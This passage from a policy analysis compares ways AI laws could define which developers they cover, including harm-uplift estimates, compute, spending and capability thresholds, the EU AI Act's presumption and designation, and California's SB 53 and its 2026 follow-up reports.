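where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. If an attack has several stages, P is the product of the chances of getting through each one, given success in the earlier stages. The harm due to AI is the difference between E with the model and E without it, added up over all kinds of attack.

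Suppose criminals try 10,000 times a year to lock companies' files and demand a ransom, and each success does $2 million of harm. They get into the network in half of their attempts, spread through it in 20 percent of those cases, and lock the files in 10 percent of the cases where they spread. P, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is therefore 1 percent, and the yearly harm is $200 million. A new model doubles the chance of spreading, to 40 percent, and attracts 5,000 more attempts a year. The yearly harm rises to 15,000 × 0.02 × $2 million = $600 million, of which the model added $400 million.

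The method then multiplies the added harm by a factor for how the developer releases the model. Public access through the developer's own service counts as 1, which leaves the added harm in this example at $400 million. Access for vetted customers only might count as 0.3, reducing it to $120 million, and free downloading as 1.5, raising it to $600 million. With a legal threshold of $500 million, this developer would be covered only if it let anyone download the model. Adjusting for release is sensible when choosing safeguards but awkward when deciding which developers a law covers, because a developer could change its status by changing its release plan.

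The answer also depends on uncertain numbers. If the model raised the chance of spreading to 50 percent instead of 40, it would add $550 million and cross the limit even if it were not free to download. Anterola and colleagues describe their inputs as illustrative. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. By comparison, Americans reported losses of $16.6 billion to the FBI in 2024. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to set any number.

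For automated AI research, in which AI systems build better ones, they propose watching the pace of progress. A regulator would choose a measure of AI progress, establish the past trend and check whether a new model breaks it. If the recent pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index doubled, the highest score would be 3.5 points above the trend after three months, only slightly more than the uncertainty in the scores, and 7 points above it after six. This could warn a government of runaway progress, but it would do badly by the yardstick as a coverage threshold, because it would pick out the developer that broke the trend and miss a competitor six months behind.

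Capability testing also requires a way to decide which models to test. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Arnold and Bernardo, 2025), a set of comments on the draft California Report, recommends compute as the first filter and capability evaluations as the complement. How well this works depends on where the filter is set. At 10^26 operations, it would exclude DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot before anyone tested their models. To include the largest estimated run of each, it would have to be below 5.8 × 10^24. A filter at 3 × 10^24 would catch runs that cost about $4 million at the prices used earlier. That threshold would be acceptable if the only consequence were a test that someone other than the developer runs and pays for, but much too low if crossing it meant a yearly audit.

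### Regulating companies by what they spend on research

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that a law cover the large companies at the frontier, whatever models they are building, because they would rather not judge models at this stage. American law often treats banks and insurers this way. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. A failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky, whereas a pill that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later.

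Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. A legislature could count spending on compute alone, or combine the spending test with another condition.

The main attraction of a spending test is how it handles reasoning models. A compute threshold applied to each model would almost certainly have missed OpenAI's o1-mini, even though that model beat many larger ones at mathematics and programming. A spending test covers OpenAI as a company, whether the next gain comes from pre-training, reinforcement learning or running a model for longer before it answers. It also avoids having to decide whether to count a failed stretch of training twice, or what "training compute" means for a model that keeps learning after release.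 Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a harder case, in which a covered model discovers a much more efficient design and the developer uses it to train a new model below the threshold. Under a spending test, no one has to decide whether the new model should be covered because of its origin.

Regulating the company also lets a law impose duties that address dangers not tied to a particular model, such as a foreign government stealing a valuable training method or a hostile employee sabotaging a laboratory's security systems. It simplifies disclosure too. SB 53 requires a public report for each new or substantially modified frontier model, so someone has to decide when a change is substantial. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have companies report new abilities at regular intervals and disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious risk, whether or not the company calls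 the result a new model.

They accept, as a possible intermediate step, a mixed design in which one training run above 10^26 operations would bring the whole company under the law. SB 53 already does part of this. Its whistleblower protections cover all of a frontier developer's safety staff, but the safety plans it requires cover only frontier models.

The next table compares the spending test with SB 53's heavier duties for some of the companies discussed earlier.

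| Company | More than $1 billion a year on AI research | SB 53's heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| Halden Research (invented; $3 billion in capital, no sales) | Covered once it plans to spend over $1 billion in a year | Not covered |
| Orrin's subsidiary (invented; outdated model, rich parent) | Not covered if its spending is close to the $150 million cost of its run | Covered |
| Tarn Labs (invented; 60 employees, efficient methods) | Not covered | Not covered |
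| Nvidia | Almost certainly covered | Depends on Nemotron 4 |
| DeepSeek | Unknown, probably not covered | Not covered |

The spending test corrects both of SB 53's errors for Halden and Orrin, but because it still measures money, it misses developers who reach the frontier cheaply. The final run for DeepSeek's V4-Pro would cost about $13 million at the prices used earlier, so DeepSeek would meet the test only if that run were about 1.3 percent or less of its yearly research budget. The test would also wrongly include Nvidia for as long as its models trail the frontier.

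Ball and Ramakrishnan are probably right that a legislature would have to revise a spending threshold less often than a compute threshold. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute grew 1.8-fold from 2024 to 2025. At that rate, a fixed spending threshold would shrink by a factor of about six in three years relative to the leading company's budget. If training compute grew 2.7- to 4.1-fold a year, a fixed compute threshold would shrink by a factor of 20 to 69 relative to the largest run over the same period. However, one company's projected budget is weak evidence for the whole industry.

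Accounting could cause more trouble for a spending threshold than its proponents acknowledge. Suppose a laboratory buys $3 billion of chips in January and uses them for five years. If "spent" means cash paid, the laboratory passes the threshold in the first year and might fall below it in the second. If the law spreads the cost over the chips' life, as is usual in accounting, the laboratory spends $600 million a year on them and might never qualify. Planned spending is even harder to check, because it exists only in the company's own budget, which the board can change quickly.

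Ball and Ramakrishnan do answer a related worry, that a developer could split its research spending among several companies to keep each below $1 billion. They argue that courts and regulators have long treated firms under common control as one in banking, labor and bankruptcy law, and that an artificial split would be conspicuous because so few companies are at the frontier. This is convincing for a well-known American laboratory, but common control would be harder to detect in a group of foreign companies with secret accounts.

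A larger gap is that a law covering only the biggest research spenders won't reach models well behind the frontier if dangerous abilities spread to them. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer to this. They suggest investing heavily in society's defenses, and argue that the leading companies would still need their own rules because their models would carry the least familiar risks. That reply is sound, but it amounts to an argument for a second law to cover the other models, and that law could not use research spending as its threshold.

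### Presumption, rebuttal and designation in the EU

The stricter duties in the EU's AI Act apply to general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", which the act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. The act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, but a developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

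The European Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the covered group, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII, which mix stand-ins for compute with benchmark results and user numbers. Crossing 10^25 operations brings a model under the stricter rules at first, but designation means that a model below that threshold can be covered too, whereas the American states' rules apply only above their threshold.

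In principle, this design could correct most of the errors that result from using a compute threshold. Alibaba's largest estimated training run, at 1.5 × 10^25 operations, is above the European threshold. The estimates for DeepSeek and Moonshot are below it, but strong benchmark results would give the Commission grounds to designate their models. Mistral and Nvidia have each trained a model above the threshold, but both companies were well over a year behind the frontier in September 2026. Either could reasonably argue for exempting a new model of similar standing.

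All of this depends on officials reaching the right decision in time. The act doesn't define how far behind a model must be before it no longer counts as one of the most advanced. Anyone who wants to copy the rebuttal or the power of designation should first find out what the Commission has decided under each, if anything, because if officials never accept a rebuttal, the procedure adds paperwork without changing which models are covered.

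The rebuttal is the safer of the two to copy. It puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has the test results, and a developer that does nothing knows it is covered. It also adjusts by itself, since a model that was among the best when its training began becomes easier to exempt as others overtake it. However, developers have to pay for the evidence, which burdens small companies most.

Official designation makes it harder for developers to plan. A developer that trains a model with 6 × 10^24 operations can't know whether officials will designate it until it is too late to follow any rules on training. Giving officials discretion also invites lobbying. If the Commission had to decide whether a French company's model was too weak to regulate, it could come under pressure to decide either way, and a decision to designate a Chinese competitor's model might look like trade policy. A legislature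 could reduce these problems by requiring published reasons and a deadline, and by limiting designated models to duties that a developer can still carry out after training, such as testing and incident reports.

Bullock and colleagues suggest that an AI law could borrow from American chemical law by separating models that regulators understand from those they don't. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances already made in the United States, and anything not on the list counts as new and needs the agency's permission. AI models would leave the frontier category as officials became familiar with them, which fits the reason Toner and Fist gave for a moving definition. But two AI models are never identical in the way two samples of a chemical are, so officials would have to decide when a new model is similar enough to a familiar one.

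### Who may change the number

American export controls on supercomputers show that a technical threshold can fail when officials update it too slowly. In the 1990s, the rules defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon reached the limit, so the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself stopped making sense, and according to Bullock and colleagues the controls were ineffective at best for several years. Officials needed the power to replace the measure as well as to raise the number on schedule.

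The AI Act lets the European Commission amend its thresholds and add benchmarks and indicators in response to technological changes, such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware.

California gave its officials much less power to change which developers are covered. An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of this power among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. Opponents had a fair point, since the attorney general also enforces the act and would have decided both whom the law covers and whom to prosecute. The legislature could have given the power to a different agency, but instead it told the Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier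 model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year and send it recommendations. The first are due by January 1, 2027.

The legislature would then have to turn the recommendation into a bill, and an ordinary California bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, a year after the department's advice. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, it would fall by nearly two-thirds in that year. The department could recommend a figure for the year in which the change would take effect, but the range of plausible halving times is wide enough that the figure would be a guess. It might do better to recommend that the legislature delegate the choice of number while keeping control of the principle.

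Federal agencies can also be slow to change regulations. An agency normally has to publish a proposal, take and answer comments, and wait at least 30 days after publishing the final rule, which takes several months to several years in all. White House review of major rules typically adds several months. Agencies can skip steps for good cause, as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the waiting period for a rule on selling advanced chips to China.

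Courts have also become less willing to accept an agency's reading of an unclear law. In 2010, the Department of Energy defined "small electric motor" to include motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower weren't small. The court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the department. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, a court would have to decide for itself which reading was better. An agency that set a new compute figure under a vague mandate to regulate "frontier models" could therefore lose if a court preferred a different reading. Bullock and colleagues advise Congress to authorize updates explicitly. They warn that permission to change only the compute figure might not let an agency switch to a better measure, while very broad permission could face a constitutional challenge. CAISI would need explicit authorization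 to write the definition that the Center for Data Innovation wants.

Arnold and Bernardo call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. They see three obstacles and suggest a remedy for each. They propose reviews on a fixed schedule, with adequate notice, because companies fear surprises. They would name a competent agency and give it data and staff, because state agencies may lack the expertise. They also suggest a purpose clause, because legislators fear that an agency will extend the law far beyond its purpose. The clause would limit future updates, for instance "only to those models that represent the most advanced models to date" in some field, or to those that substantially increase a named risk. A drafter could add a numerical limit, such as letting the agency move the compute threshold by no more than a factor of three a year. The threshold could then keep up with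 an eight-month halving time without suddenly covering developers that had been far below it.

They also recommend a procedure for exempting individual models, for example after months of use in which a model has not contributed to the risk that the law addresses. SB 53 has no such procedure. Adding one would give a frontier developer that has fallen behind a way to leave the law's scope without changing the threshold for anyone else.

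### The two November 2026 reports

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is one of two reports that appeared shortly before the Department of Technology's first deadline. It treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. SB 53's thresholds are fixed for now, so officials' immediate choices are about how to interpret them, such as whose revenue counts and whether a company that modifies a model must count the compute used to train the original. The report describes the law's aim as producing evidence for later policy. By that standard, wrongly excluding a developer does more harm than the modest cost of SB 53's duties would suggest, because the state gets no evidence from that developer.

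The other report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, comes from California's Government Operations Agency and proposes much heavier duties. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could order a company to shut down a model in an emergency, and could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input.

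The governor's announcement refers to standards for "all AI developers" but also to independent oversight of "powerful AI models". Read literally, "all AI developers" would include a travel site that fine-tunes a downloaded model for customer service, and independent testing at every stage could cost the site more than the model did. If the legislature instead applied the new duties only to SB 53's large frontier developers, the state could not order Halden Research to shut down a dangerous model, because Halden has no revenue.

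One threshold is unlikely to suit all of these powers. Continuous testing costs every covered developer money each year, so it needs a fairly narrow test, such as a low compute filter followed by a capability evaluation. Until the state uses it, an emergency shutdown power costs a developer little beyond preparing a shutdown procedure, so it could extend to any general-purpose model that officials find to be an immediate danger, whatever its developer earns. A cap on recursive self-improvement concerns work inside the laboratory, often on models that no customer has seen. Revenue would therefore be a particularly poor guide to which developers the cap should cover. Spending on AI research would be a better guide, although a small company with very efficient methods could still escape the cap.
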